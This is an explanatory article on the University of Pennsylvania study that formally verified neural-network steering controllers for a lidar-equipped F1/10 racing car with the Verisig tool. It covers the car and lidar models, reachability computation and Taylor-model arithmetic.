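# Verifying a lidar-based neural steering controller on an F1/10 racing car

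## What does it mean to verify a neural controller on a small racing car?

In 2019 and 2020, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania trained small neural networks to steer a one-tenth-scale racing car along a hallway and around a corner, then tried to prove mathematically that the car could not hit a wall. The car's only sensor in this work is a lidar, which sends out laser beams in many directions and measures the distance to the nearest obstacle along each. A neural network takes in those distances and outputs a steering angle. The throttle stays constant, so the network cannot slow the car down. The corner is a 90-degree right turn between walls, and the group assumed that every turn was like this, so the whole track is a square.

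In computer science, verifying a system means proving that it has a stated property in every case the assumptions allow. A test run shows only what happens from one starting point, and the car might behave differently if it started a centimeter to the left. The Penn group let the car start anywhere in a band 20 centimeters wide in the middle of the hallway, and wanted to prove that from every point in the band it would stay at least 0.3 meters from the walls for seven seconds. That is long enough for the car to reach top speed, get through the turn and travel to roughly the middle of the next hallway.

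Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues presented *Case Study* (2020) at an ACM conference on hybrid systems and control in April 2020. The Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded the work. Five of the six authors had also written the paper that introduced Verisig, the verification tool they used, so the study is in part a stress test of the group's own software. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) had circulated a preprint under the same title in October 2019. The two versions differ in their results for some of the controllers, and the published version supersedes the preprint.

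### The F1/10 car

The car belongs to a platform that many laboratories use. O'Kelly, Abbas and colleagues (2019) explain in *F1/10* that the name refers to the vehicle's scale and to Formula 1. The lower half of the car is a commercial four-wheel-drive chassis with a top speed of 40 miles per hour. A plate on top holds the electronics: an NVIDIA Jetson TX2 computer, a Hokuyo scanning lidar, two cameras and an inertial sensor. The building instructions and software are free. Researchers use such cars because experiments at the limits of a full-size vehicle are expensive and dangerous, though repairs after a crash can still be laborious. O'Kelly and colleagues note that replacing one broken plastic part of the front steering requires taking 20 parts off the car.

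The platform developed around a racing competition set up by PRECISE, a research center at Penn. The first event took place in Pittsburgh, and PRECISE's brochure for sponsors, *Autonomous Racing Competition* (2016), gives the dates as October 1 and 2, 2016. All teams build the same baseline car and compete through their algorithms. The University of Virginia and the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia helped start the project, and by early 2019 teams from more than a dozen universities had raced. The organization has since changed its name to RoboRacer. *Advancing Autonomous Racing* (Charles, Maghsoumi and Fallah, 2025) describes the change as recent, and much of the literature still uses the names F1/10 or F1TENTH.

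The Penn study used only a small part of the car's capabilities. It did not use the cameras or the inertial sensor, and the fixed throttle limited the car to a top speed of about 2.4 meters per second (a little over 5 miles per hour).

A lidar scan is a long list of numbers, and it is hard to write a rule by hand that turns the scan into a good steering angle. Reinforcement learning can instead train a neural network to do this, by having it try out actions in a simulation and giving it a numerical reward for the good ones. But the resulting networks can fail in ways that look arbitrary, because a slight change in the input sometimes produces a drastically different output. In 2019, O'Kelly and colleagues thought neural control straight from sensor to steering had spread slowly among self-driving cars because its performance was so hard to verify.

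### Why a proof about the network is not enough

Ten times a second, the lidar scans the hallway, the controller (a neural network) turns the scan into a steering angle, and the car moves, which changes the next scan. This cycle is called the *closed loop*. Everything in the loop except the controller is called the *plant*, which here includes the hallway, the lidar, and the car's motion. A seven-second run repeats the cycle 70 times, so a slightly wrong steering angle in the first second affects every later scan.

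One can study the network outside the loop. Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *Verisig*, write the two tasks down side by side. Let *h* be the network, *y* its input and *u* its output. Verifying the network means proving a statement of the form

if *y* satisfies condition ξ and *u* = *h*(*y*), then *u* satisfies condition ψ.

Verifying the system means proving a statement about the state *x* of the plant:

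if the starting state satisfies ξ, then *x*(*t*) satisfies ψ at every later time *t*.

Only the statement about the system involves time. Specialists call verification of the network alone *open-loop* and verification of the whole cycle *closed-loop*.

Proving a statement about a network's inputs and outputs may do little to show that the car is safe. For example, the last layer of every steering network here limits the steering angle to between −15 and 15 degrees, so we know without any computation that a bounded scan yields a bounded steering angle. But a network that always steers hard left, and so drives the car into a wall, also has this property.

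A more demanding property might be that the network steers right whenever there is a wall close ahead and open space on the right. A car whose network satisfies this property can still clip the inside corner by turning too early or hit the wall in front by turning too late, depending on its speed and how sharply it responds. Checking the network on the scans that matter also requires knowing which scans the car will meet. These depend on where the network's earlier outputs have taken the car, so nobody can list them by examining the network alone.

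The difference mattered for ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its designers computed the right advice in advance and stored it in a very large table, which researchers compressed into 45 small neural networks for an early prototype. These networks were often used to test open-loop tools, which checked properties such as whether the network commands a turn when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran (2022) analyzed the closed loop in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows each command at once, and an intruder that flies in a straight line. Even under these favorable assumptions, they found encounters in which an aircraft following the networks' commands came within 500 feet of the intruder at the same altitude, which counts as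 a near mid-air collision.

Tools for verifying neural networks cannot, in most cases, be extended to include the car, as Ivanov and colleagues explain in the Verisig paper. These tools describe a network with piecewise linear constraints, and the car's motion does not fit that form. One could train a second network to imitate the car and verify the two networks together, but it is unclear what a result about the imitation implies for the original.

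### Reachable sets, and what a computer can say about them

The car's *state* at a given moment consists of its position (two numbers), speed and heading. The *reachable set* at a given time contains every state the modeled car can be in at that time, from any allowed start. The system is safe if, at every time step *t* up to a final step *T*, the reachable set contains no state that is unsafe at *t* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026, *Closing the Loop*).

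A simpler example than the Penn car is a toy car that drives straight toward a wall at 2 meters per second, starting between 10.0 and 10.2 meters away. A sensor measures the distance every tenth of a second. At the first reading of 3 meters or less, the car begins to brake, losing 1 meter per second of speed each second, so it stops after 2 seconds and 2 meters. Because the car travels 0.2 meters between readings, it begins to brake between 3.0 and 2.8 meters from the wall and stops between 1.0 and 0.8 meters from it. That interval is the reachable set of its final positions. If the car must stay at least 0.3 meters from the wall, this short calculation shows that it is safe from all of the infinitely many possible starting points.

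The toy car is also a *hybrid system*, a model that combines continuous motion with jumps between discrete modes. Its two modes are cruising and braking, and within each a differential equation governs how distance and speed change. The car jumps from one mode to the other when a condition called a guard is met, here a reading of 3 meters or less. In a hybrid system, a jump can also reset a variable, such as a clock that returns to zero after each sensor reading. In the model of the racing car, many of the jumps come from the lidar. As the car turns, a beam that was hitting the wall in front starts to hit a side wall, and a different formula then gives its length. If the starting band allows the beam to hit either wall, the computation has to follow both cases.

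The toy car's reachable set can be worked out by hand. For hybrid systems in general, however, reachability is undecidable, which means no algorithm can determine for every such system whether it can ever reach a given set of states. Some special classes are easier, but the racing car, with its nonlinear motion and lidar, doesn't belong to any of them. Tools therefore compute an *overapproximation*, a set that is guaranteed to contain all the reachable states but may also contain others.

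Suppose the toy car never stops closer than 0.8 meters to the wall, and a tool reports that it stops between 0.6 and 1.1 meters away. The computed interval is wider than the true one at both ends, but it is enough to prove that the car obeys a 0.3-meter rule, because it contains every true stopping distance and lies entirely beyond 0.3 meters. If the rule were 0.7 meters, the car would still obey it, but the tool could not prove this. The same output could have come from a car that really does stop at 0.65 meters, so it doesn't show whether the distances between 0.6 and 0.7 are real or a product of the tool's rounding.

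So an overapproximation can prove that a controller is safe, but not that it is dangerous, because a proof can also fail when the computation is too coarse. In the Penn results, the tool did not finish with some of the controllers, but that alone is no evidence that those controllers are bad. Showing danger requires an actual run that ends badly. Bak and Tran looked for such runs by making their method's grid finer whenever it failed to prove safety, until they found specific encounters in which the original networks also led to a collision.

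The surplus in the computed set tends to grow over time because each step starts from the enlarged result of the previous one. *Vancomycert* (2026), a paper on a verified drug-delivery system, gives this as the reason closed-loop tools, including a later version of Verisig, can verify behavior only over a finite time. The Penn proofs, which cover seven seconds, are limited in this way. One remedy is to cut the starting band into narrow slices and verify each separately, which keeps the sets small but requires many more computations.

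A completed proof guarantees safety only if its assumptions are true. Suppose the toy car is on a polished floor where braking reduces its speed by only 0.7 meters per second each second. It now needs almost 2.9 meters to stop. If it begins to brake 3.0 meters from the wall, it stops 14 centimeters short, but if it begins at 2.8 meters, it hits the wall. The proof contains no mistake, but it assumed a braking rate of 1, which is false on this floor. A controller is always verified in a model, and only measurement can show whether the model fits the hallway. In the Penn model, each laser beam returns the distance to the wall it hits. In the real building, some surfaces were shiny enough to deflect beams, and some of the controllers with complete proofs crashed there.

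### The two aims of the study

Ivanov and colleagues wanted to learn how large a system existing tools could verify, and under what conditions a controller proven safe would also drive the real car safely.

The question of size was open because earlier demonstrations had each been easy in some respect. In most of them, the network received the state of the plant directly, as a few numbers such as position and velocity. One earlier study did use lidar, but the orientation of its beams stayed fixed. A full scan in the Penn setup has 1,081 beams, each of which is an input to the network and can switch from one wall to another. The group varied the number of beams, the size of the network and the training method until they reached the tool's limit, at around 40 beams. They had good reason to care about many inputs, because neural networks are most useful for tasks that have them, and a method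 that works only on a few numbers misses this main application. In September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues still called scalability the central obstacle and said that the best solvers do not yet handle the network sizes and nonlinear dynamics of practical autonomous systems.

A proof about the model may not hold for the real car because of the *sim-to-real gap*, the difference between how a system behaves in its model and in the world. To measure this gap, the group drove the real car with the trained networks in a hallway of the same dimensions as the modeled one. Verification papers that stop at the proof give readers little basis for judging how well it applies to the real system.

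The two aims conflict to some extent. A proof is feasible only if the model is simple, but each simplification is a place where the real car may differ from the model. For example, the group assumed a constant throttle to keep both the equations and the verification manageable. It is hard to know whether a simplification is harmless before the car has driven, so the group first modeled the car and its lidar, trained networks on the model, and verified them against the same model, and only then ran them on the real car.

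## How were the car, the hallway and the lidar turned into equations?

Verisig can compute a reachable set only for a system written as equations. The neural controller already has this form, since a trained network is a fixed formula. For the plant, Ivanov and colleagues needed two models. The *dynamics model* takes the car's current state and steering angle and gives the rate at which the state changes. The *observation model* takes the car's state and gives the lidar scan the car receives in that state.

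### The car as a bicycle

A car with front steering turns much like a bicycle, so engineers often model it as one, with a single front wheel and a single rear wheel on the car's center line. The Penn group chose the kinematic version of this model, which ignores forces and assumes that the wheels roll in the direction they point. It has few constants to determine and matches a real car's motion reasonably well below 5 meters per second, and the car here reaches only about half that speed.

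The state consists of the position (*x* and *y*), the speed *v* and the heading *θ*. These four numbers change according to the following equations:

d*x*/d*t* = *v* cos(*θ* + *β*)

d*y*/d*t* = *v* sin(*θ* + *β*)

d*v*/d*t* = −*c*ₐ*v* + *c*ₐ*c*ₘ(*u* − *c*ₕ)

d*θ*/d*t* = *v* cos *β* tan *δ* / *L*

Here *u* is the throttle and *δ* is the steering angle. *L* is the sum of the distances from the car's center of mass to its front and to its rear. The constants *c*ₐ, *c*ₘ and *c*ₕ describe how the car accelerates, how strong its motor is, and how much throttle it needs before it moves.

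The remaining symbol, *β*, is the *slip angle*, the angle between the direction in which the car points and the direction in which its center of mass moves. It depends on the steering. With the center of mass halfway along the car, as here, *β* = arctan(½ tan *δ*), which comes to 7.6 degrees when the steering is at its limit of 15 degrees. Most verification tools for hybrid systems cannot handle the arctangent, so the group set *β* to zero. They argued that the slip angle is usually fairly small at low speeds, and they saw no significant difference in how well the model predicted the car's motion. The equations for position and heading then become

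d*x*/d*t* = *v* cos *θ*, d*y*/d*t* = *v* sin *θ*, d*θ*/d*t* = *v* tan *δ* / *L*.

Even in this form, the equations are nonlinear, which makes reachable sets hard to compute. For example, if the car's heading is uncertain by a few degrees, its possible positions after a second of driving lie along an arc, which a simple shape such as a rectangle can only enclose loosely.

The group found the constants by system identification, fitting a model to the measured behavior of the real machine. They obtained *c*ₐ = 1.633, *c*ₘ = 0.2 and *c*ₕ = 4. The center of mass is 0.225 meters from both the front and the rear, so *L* is 0.45 meters.

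The speed equation contains neither the position nor the steering angle, so one can solve it by hand. The two terms on the right cancel, and the speed stops changing, at *v* = *c*ₘ(*u* − *c*ₕ). The group fixed the throttle at 16, so the top speed is 0.2 × (16 − 4) = 2.4 meters per second. At a throttle of 4 the modeled car would stand still, and each unit above 4 adds 0.2 meters per second to its final speed. The constant *c*ₐ determines how quickly the car reaches that speed. If it starts from rest, its speed after *t* seconds is 2.4 × (1 − e^(−1.633*t*)), or 1.9 meters per second after one second and 2.3 after two. Over the seven seconds of the proof it covers about 15.3 meters.

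### Two values for the turning rate

A car that holds a constant steering angle *δ* drives in a circle whose radius is its speed divided by its turning rate. In the bicycle model the speed cancels, which leaves *L* / tan *δ*, where *L* is the wheelbase. At the steering limit of 15 degrees, the published equations give a radius of 0.45 / 0.268, or 1.68 meters.

*Verisig 2.0*, a later paper by Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, gives a different equation for the same car's turning rate. It uses the car as one of ten benchmarks for an improved version of their tool and lists each benchmark's equations in a table. The speed equation matches the earlier one (its constant of 0.3266 is 1.633 × 0.2), but the turning rate is *v* tan *δ* / 0.225, with half the earlier divisor. This halves the turning radius at full steering to 0.84 meters, so at top speed the car would complete a 90-degree turn in 0.55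 seconds instead of 1.10.

The difference is large for a hallway that is only 1.5 meters wide. Suppose the car drives along the middle of one hallway, turns on a circular arc, and comes out in the middle of the next. With a radius of 1.68 meters, it passes the inside corner at a distance of 37 centimeters, only 7 more than the minimum that the proof has to establish. With a radius of 0.84 meters, it passes at 71 centimeters. To keep the minimum distance on such a path, the car with the 0.45-meter divisor has to steer at 13.8 degrees or more, close to its maximum, while the car in the benchmark table needs only 7 degrees. A controller could also swing wide, so these figures don't determine whether a given controller is safe. But the two sets of equations describe cars that differ greatly in how tightly they can turn, so a proof about one does not apply to the other.

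The value 0.45 fits the geometry of a bicycle better, because the turning radius depends on the whole distance between the front and rear wheels. The table may contain an error. It also uses *u* for both the throttle and the steering angle, so it is clearly a shorthand. Anyone who rebuilds the benchmark from the table should check the divisor in the group's published training, simulation and verification code. The calculations below use 0.45.

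### A square track with one kind of corner

*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) reuses the simulated car and gives the dimensions of its track. The hallway is 1.5 meters wide, and each side of the square is 20 meters long. In several of the simulations, the car starts in the middle of the hallway, 0.75 meters from the left wall and 9 meters from the wall in front. The 20-centimeter starting band of the Penn proofs therefore runs from 65 to 85 centimeters from the left wall.

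Because every corner is the same, the group had to model only one. Four walls matter there: the left and right walls of the hallway the car is in, the front wall it is driving toward, and the near wall of the next hallway, which meets the right wall at the inside corner of the turn. After the turn, the front wall is on the car's left and the near wall is on its right. Both hallways have the same width, so the car's distances from the left and front walls determine its distances from the other two.

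Ivanov and colleagues divide the track into three regions according to how many walls the lidar can reach. In the preprint, they call Region 2 the worst case because all four walls are within reach there. They give the lidar formula only for Region 2, since the other regions are special cases of it. On a straight stretch far from any corner, for example, the lidar can reach only the left and right walls.

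### What the lidar delivers

A full scan has 1,081 rays, spaced a quarter of a degree apart, from −135 to 135 degrees relative to the car's heading. Lidars of this type usually measure distances well beyond 5 meters, but the group found their unit unreliable past that point, so they set the range in the model to 5 meters. A ray that meets no obstacle within that range gives a reading of 5 meters. Because of hardware problems, the group also discarded the outermost 20 degrees on each side, which left a field of view from −115 to 115 degrees.

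The group kept 21 rays from these 230 degrees for most of the controllers, and 41 or 61 for a few. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2021) report in *Verifying the Safety of Autonomous Systems with Neural Network Controllers* that the first of the 21 rays points at −115 degrees and the rest follow in steps of 11.5 degrees. Lin and colleagues instead have the 21 rays cover 135 degrees on each side, which would put them 13.5 degrees apart. If the larger scans are also evenly spaced, neighboring rays are 5.75 degrees apart with 41 rays and 3.8 degrees apart with 61. A 21-ray scan is coarse, with neighboring rays 60 centimeters apart at a distance of three meters.

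At top speed, the car travels 24 centimeters in the tenth of a second between two scans, and its heading changes by about 8 degrees if the steering is at its limit.

Because the lidar's range is short, its readings may not show how far the car has come at the start of a run. Suppose the car starts from rest 9 meters from the front wall and drives straight down the middle of the hallway. For the first 3.8 meters, or a little over two seconds, all 21 readings stay constant because the side walls look the same everywhere and the front wall is out of range. The first reading to change is from the ray 11.5 degrees to the right of the heading, which stops hitting the right wall and passes the inside corner. Shortly afterward, the front wall comes within 5 meters and the reading straight ahead begins to fall.

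### Which wall a ray hits, and how long it is

In a general environment, a simulator has to trace each ray through a map until it hits something. The group assumed a sequence of plain hallways so they could write the length of each ray as a formula in the car's position and heading.

To find a ray's length, first add the ray's angle relative to the car, *α*, to the car's heading, *θ*. The sum *φ* is the direction of the ray in the hallway. A direction of 0 degrees points straight at the front wall, positive angles are to the left of that, and negative angles to the right, so −90 degrees points straight down the next hallway. (If the sum falls outside the range from −180 to 180 degrees, add or subtract 360.) The ray, the wall and the perpendicular from the car to the wall form a right triangle. The length of the ray is therefore the perpendicular distance to the wall divided by the cosine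 of the angle between the ray and the perpendicular. Each wall has its own perpendicular, which gives four cases:

| Direction of the ray | Wall it hits | Length of the ray |
|---|---|---|
| *φ* ≤ *θ*ᵣ | right wall | distance to right wall / cos(90° + *φ*) |
| *θ*ᵣ < *φ* ≤ −90° | near wall of the next hallway | distance to near wall / cos(180° + *φ*) |
| −90° < *φ* ≤ *θ*ₗ | front wall | distance to front wall / cos *φ* |
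| *φ* > *θ*ₗ | left wall | distance to left wall / cos(90° − *φ*) |

The two angles *θ*ₗ and *θ*ᵣ decide which wall a ray hits. They are the directions from the car to the two corners: *θ*ₗ to the far left corner, where the left wall meets the front wall, and *θ*ᵣ to the inside corner. A ray that points further left than the far left corner must hit the left wall, and one that points a little to the right of that corner must hit the front wall. Both angles follow from the car's position:

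*θ*ₗ = arctan(distance to left wall / distance to front wall)

*θ*ᵣ = −90° − arctan(distance to near wall / distance to right wall)

A ray at −90 degrees runs parallel to both walls of the next hallway and hits nothing, so the lidar reports its maximum distance of 5 meters.

As an example, put the car exactly in the middle of the corner, 0.75 meters from the left wall, from the front wall, and from the lines along which the other two walls run. The far left corner is then at 45 degrees and the inside corner at −135. Let the car be halfway through its turn, with a heading of −45 degrees. Five of its 21 rays give these readings:

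| Ray's angle to the car (*α*) | Direction in the hallway (*φ*) | Wall | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| −92° | −137° | right wall | 1.10 m |
| −57.5° | −102.5° | near wall | 3.47 m |
| 0° | −45° | front wall | 1.06 m |
| 80.5° | 35.5° | front wall | 0.92 m |
| 92° | 47° | left wall | 1.03 m |

The ray at 92 degrees points only 2 degrees past the far left corner. If the car's heading were 3 degrees further right, the ray would hit the front wall instead, so a reachable set containing both headings would split into two paths.

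In this example the reading barely changes at the switch, because the two walls meet at the corner and both formulas give the same length there. At the inside corner, the reading can jump while the car is still approaching. Suppose the car is in the middle of the hallway, one meter short of the inside corner and 2.5 meters from the front wall. The corner is 36.9 degrees to the right. A ray that points slightly further right hits the right wall after 1.25 meters, while one that points slightly less far right passes the corner and hits the front wall after 3.1 meters. One of the 21 rays points 34.5 degrees to the right of the car's heading, so if the car turns right by 2.5 degrees, that ray's reading drops by almost two meters.

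### Rays that graze a wall

A small change in heading can also change a reading a great deal when the ray stays on the same wall. If the wall is 0.75 meters away and the ray strikes it 80 degrees off the perpendicular, nearly parallel to the wall, the reading is 0.75 / cos 80°, or 4.32 meters. If the heading is uncertain by one degree either way, the angle lies between 79 and 81 degrees, and the reading can lie anywhere from 3.93 to 4.79 meters, a range of 86 centimeters.

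For a ray that meets the same wall at a right angle, the same one-degree error adds only about a tenth of a millimeter to the 0.75-meter reading. The formula divides by the cosine, which hardly changes near 0 degrees but approaches zero near 90 degrees. In the preprint, Ivanov and colleagues give this division as one reason it is hard to keep the approximation error small in the reachability computation.

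Errors in position also grow, though by less. Moving the car one centimeter sideways changes the perpendicular reading by one centimeter and the grazing reading by almost six. The car starts between 65 and 85 centimeters from the wall, and across that range the reading at 80 degrees varies from 3.74 to 4.89 meters.

The lidar's 5-meter range limits how sensitive its readings are to the car's heading. With the wall 0.75 meters away, any ray more than 81.4 degrees off the perpendicular is longer than 5 meters, so the lidar reports 5 regardless of the exact heading. The most sensitive readings are the longest ones below that limit. At the start of a run, they come from the rays 11.5 degrees to either side of straight ahead, which hit the side walls 78.5 degrees off the perpendicular and read 3.76 meters. One of these two rays is also the first to detect the turn, so a designer could not simply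 leave the pair out.

Uncertain readings also make the steering angle uncertain, and with it the next heading. At top speed and with nearly straight wheels, a difference of 1.9 degrees in the steering angle changes the heading at the next scan by one degree, the same uncertainty in heading that spread the grazing reading over 86 centimeters. How much of this spread reaches the steering depends on how strongly the network responds to the grazing rays.

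### The assumptions in the model

Some of the model's assumptions, such as constant throttle and zero slip angle, are explicit in the paper, while others follow from the form of the equations.

For the car:

- It moves like a bicycle. Its wheels roll in the direction they point and never skid sideways.
- The slip angle is zero at every steering angle.
- The throttle stays at 16, and the fitted constants keep their values throughout the run, whatever the floor or the battery charge.
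- Steering does not slow the car down, since the speed equation has no steering term.
- The front wheels take up each new steering angle instantly and hold it until the next scan, a tenth of a second later.
- The network needs no time to compute. When the 2021 journal article combines the network and the plant into one hybrid system, the physical clock stands still while the network runs.
- The car is a point. The 0.3-meter safety distance therefore has to leave room for its body as well.
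- At the start, the car's position across the hallway can vary by 20 centimeters. Its heading and its distance from the front wall have no comparable range.

For the hallway:

- The floor is level, so two dimensions describe everything that matters.
- The walls are flat and straight, with no doorways, pillars or recesses.
- The width is exactly 1.5 meters everywhere, and every corner is a right turn of exactly 90 degrees.
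- There are no people, furniture or other cars in the hallway, and nothing in it moves.

For the lidar:

- It sits at the point that represents the car, and its central ray points exactly along the car's heading.
- It measures all the rays of a scan at the same instant, exactly ten times per second.
- Every wall returns every ray, whatever the surface is made of and however shallow the angle.
- Anything more than 5 meters away produces a reading of exactly 5 meters.
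- All other readings are exact. Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, call a model of this kind *canonical*: it comes from first principles and leaves out the noise that a real environment adds. A variant in *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022) keeps the four states and the 21 rays but adds uniform random noise to each distance.

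## How does Verisig compute every path the car could take?

Once the car, the hallway and the lidar are written as equations, Verisig analyzes a seven-second run by repeating one computation 70 times. Each repetition starts with the set of states the car may be in when the lidar scans and ends with the set it may be in a tenth of a second later. The computed sets have to stay small, because a set that spreads too far overlaps the forbidden strip along the walls even if the modeled car can never reach that strip.

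### One control step

A single number *s* between −1 and 1 can describe every point in a half-centimeter-wide slice of the starting band, in the middle of the hallway, if the car's distance from the left wall is 0.75 + 0.0025*s* meters. In this example, the car is already driving at its top speed of 2.4 meters per second, pointing straight down the hallway and far from the corner, which keeps the arithmetic short. The steering rule in the third row is invented for this example, and the other rows follow from the model's equations.

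| Set | Contents |
|---|---|
| Car states | distance to left wall: 0.75 + 0.0025*s* m; heading: 0° |
| Lidar readings | ray 11.5° to the left: 3.762 + 0.0125*s* m; ray 11.5° to the right: 3.762 − 0.0125*s* m; 19 other rays |
| Steering angles | 0.3*s* + [−0.01, 0.01] degrees to the left |
| Next car states | distance to left wall: about 0.75 + 0.0022*s* m; heading: 0.16*s* + [−0.005, 0.005] degrees to the left |

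If *s* is positive, the car is right of the middle, so the network steers it left. A tenth of a second later, the car is a little closer to the middle and points slightly left. The last row then becomes the first row of the next round.

The table gives the steering angle as a *Taylor model*, which is a polynomial in *s* plus an interval that contains the polynomial's error. The same *s* appears in every row, so the polynomials preserve the relationships between readings. For example, the left and right rays always add up to 7.524 meters. A method that stored only a range for each reading would allow both rays to be long at once, which cannot happen in a hallway of fixed width. With 21 rays, it would allow a great many such impossible scans. In their 2021 journal article, Ivanov and colleagues warn that using ranges alone would vastly overapproximate the car's steering angles.

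The tool also computes the states the car passes through between two scans, so a proof covers every moment of the run. To check a set for safety, it removes the values of *s* for which the car is certainly far enough from the walls. If no values remain, that part of the run is safe.

### A neuron as a differential equation

Flow*, a program that Chen, Ábrahám and Sankaranarayanan published in 2013, computes reachable sets for nonlinear hybrid systems. The car's motion is a standard problem for Flow*, but the program can't take a neural network directly because its input consists of differential equations, guards and resets. The original idea behind Verisig was to rewrite the network in this form.

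A neuron first computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. It then passes the sum *x* through a fixed curve, the *activation function*. One common choice is the sigmoid, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Its slope at any point depends only on its height there: σ′ = σ(1 − σ). In the original Verisig paper, Ivanov and colleagues turned this property into a differential equation by adding an artificial time *t*:

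*g*(*t*, *x*) = σ(*tx*)

At *t* = 0, *g* is σ(0) = 0.5, whatever the input. From there it changes according to

d*g*/d*t* = *x* *g*(1 − *g*),

and at *t* = 1 it equals σ(*x*), the neuron's output. A tool that can solve differential equations can therefore evaluate a neuron by starting at 0.5 and following the equation for one unit of time. This time has nothing to do with the seven seconds of driving.

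The differential equation is useful when the input is a set of values. If *x* can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, the solutions all start at 0.5 and spread to cover the range from 0.599 to 0.646 at *t* = 1. Finding that range is a reachability problem of the kind that Flow* solves. The racing controllers use the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which has the same S shape but runs from −1 to 1. For tanh, *g* starts at 0 and the equation is d*g*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *g*²). Verisig handles only smooth activation functions such as these two. It does not accept the popular ReLU, which returns the larger of *x* and 0, because ReLU has a sharp bend at zero.

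Flow* solves the equation by Picard iteration, which starts from a rough guess and improves it by putting it back into the equation. For the sigmoid, the first guess is the constant 0.5. Substituting *g* = 0.5 into the right-hand side gives a slope of 0.25*x*, so the next guess is 0.5 + 0.25*xt*. Repeating the step gives 0.5 + 0.25*xt* − *x*³*t*³/48. At *t* = 1 and *x* = 0.5 this equals 0.62240, while the true value is 0.62246. Flow* then adds an interval to cover the remaining error, and the polynomial and interval together form a Taylor model.

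To convert a whole network, Verisig turns each layer into one mode of a hybrid system. The original paper shows this with a tiny network. It has two inputs, *y*₁ between 2 and 3 and *y*₂ between 1 and 2, and two sigmoid neurons. The first neuron forms the sum 0.3*y*₁ + 0.2*y*₂ + 0.1 and the second 0.1*y*₁ + 0.5*y*₂ + 0.2. The output is three times the first neuron's value plus five times the second's. The hybrid system has three modes:

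1. The first mode takes no time. As the system leaves it, a reset stores the two sums, which lie between 0.9 and 1.4 and between 0.9 and 1.5, and sets both neuron variables to 0.5.
2. In the second mode, the neuron variables follow the differential equation until *t* = 1, each with its stored sum as *x*. They end between 0.711 and 0.802 and between 0.711 and 0.818.
3. The jump to the third mode computes the output, which lies between 5.69 and 6.49.

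Each additional hidden layer adds another mode like the second. A network with *L* layers of *N* neurons becomes a system with *L* + 1 modes and 2*N* variables, plus a clock and the output. For a racing controller with 64 neurons per layer, that makes 128 variables on top of the four that describe the car. The conversion is exact, so overapproximation enters only when Flow* computes the reachable set.

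Verisig then joins this system to the plant. The last mode of the network passes the steering angle to the car's equations, and after a tenth of a second of driving, the next scan starts the network again. Flow* receives the closed loop as a single hybrid system.

The group also considered dReach, a reachability tool with stronger theoretical guarantees, but in their trials it did not scale as well as Flow*, which handled a few hundred variables.

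Ivanov and colleagues proved that an algorithm can, in theory, exactly answer questions about a sigmoid network with one hidden layer, under mild conditions on its weights. The same is true of deeper networks if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproven statement about exponentials, holds. But these results apply to the network alone, outside the control loop, and the general-purpose solvers they require scale poorly.

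### Taylor models instead of integration

The original method is slow because Flow* has to follow a curve from *t* = 0 to *t* = 1 for every neuron. A controller with two hidden layers of 64 neurons each and one output neuron has 129 neurons, so Flow* has to follow 9,030 curves for a single path of 70 control steps.

In the journal article, the group replaced this integration with a direct approximation of each neuron. Suppose the weighted sum *x* that enters a tanh neuron lies between 0.4 and 0.6. At the midpoint, 0.5, tanh has the value 0.462 and the slope 0.786, so the straight line that fits it best there is

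0.462 + 0.786(*x* − 0.5).

Taylor's theorem gives the error of this line as half the second derivative of tanh, at some point between 0.5 and *x*, times (*x* − 0.5)². On this range the second derivative lies between −0.764 and −0.650, and (*x* − 0.5)² is at most 0.01, so the error lies between about −0.004 and 0. At *x* = 0.6, for example, the line gives 0.541 and the true value is 0.537. The line and the interval [−0.004, 0] together form a first-order Taylor model of the neuron (up to rounding of the coefficients).

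Narrowing the input range makes the error smaller. Halving the range, to between 0.45 and 0.55, cuts the error bound to about a quarter, because the bound grows with the square of the distance from the midpoint. This is one reason it helps to cut the starting band into narrow slices. A higher-order polynomial also reduces the error. Adding the term −0.363(*x* − 0.5)² brings the error on the original range below 0.0002.

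For each layer of the network, the tool goes through four steps:

1. It computes the weighted sums from the Taylor models of the layer's inputs.
2. It finds an interval that contains each sum, such as 0.4 to 0.6.
3. It approximates tanh around the midpoint of that interval and bounds the error.
4. It substitutes the Taylor model of the sum for *x* in the result.

Verisig uses the interval in the second step only to bound the error. If the sum is 0.5 + 0.1*s*, the neuron's output is 0.462 + 0.0786*s* plus the error, so the output still depends on where in the slice the car started.

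The computation needs rules for adding and multiplying Taylor models. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be polynomials and *I*₁ and *I*₂ their error intervals. In the Verisig 2.0 paper, Ivanov and colleagues give the rules as

(*p*₁, *I*₁) + (*p*₂, *I*₂) = (*p*₁ + *p*₂, *I*₁ + *I*₂)

(*p*₁, *I*₁) × (*p*₂, *I*₂) = (*p*₁*p*₂, Int(*p*₁)*I*₂ + Int(*p*₂)*I*₁ + *I*₁*I*₂)

where Int(*p*) is an interval that contains all values of *p*. As an example, let *A* = 2 + 0.1*s* + [−0.01, 0.01] and *B* = 3 − 0.1*s* + [−0.02, 0.02]. In the sum, *s* cancels, which leaves 5 + [−0.03, 0.03]. If one knew only that *A* lies between 1.89 and 2.11 and *B* between 2.88 and 3.12, the sum could be anywhere from 4.77 to 5.23.

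The product of the polynomials is 6 + 0.1*s* − 0.01*s*². The first polynomial can be as large as 2.1 and the second as large as 3.1, so the product's error is at most 2.1 × 0.02 + 3.1 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.02, or about 0.073. The product then lies between 5.82 and 6.17, whereas multiplying the ranges alone gives 5.44 to 6.58. But the error interval is now several times wider than either of the original two. Multiplication scales each factor's error by the size of the other factor, and a controller with a second-order approximation in each neuron needs many multiplications.

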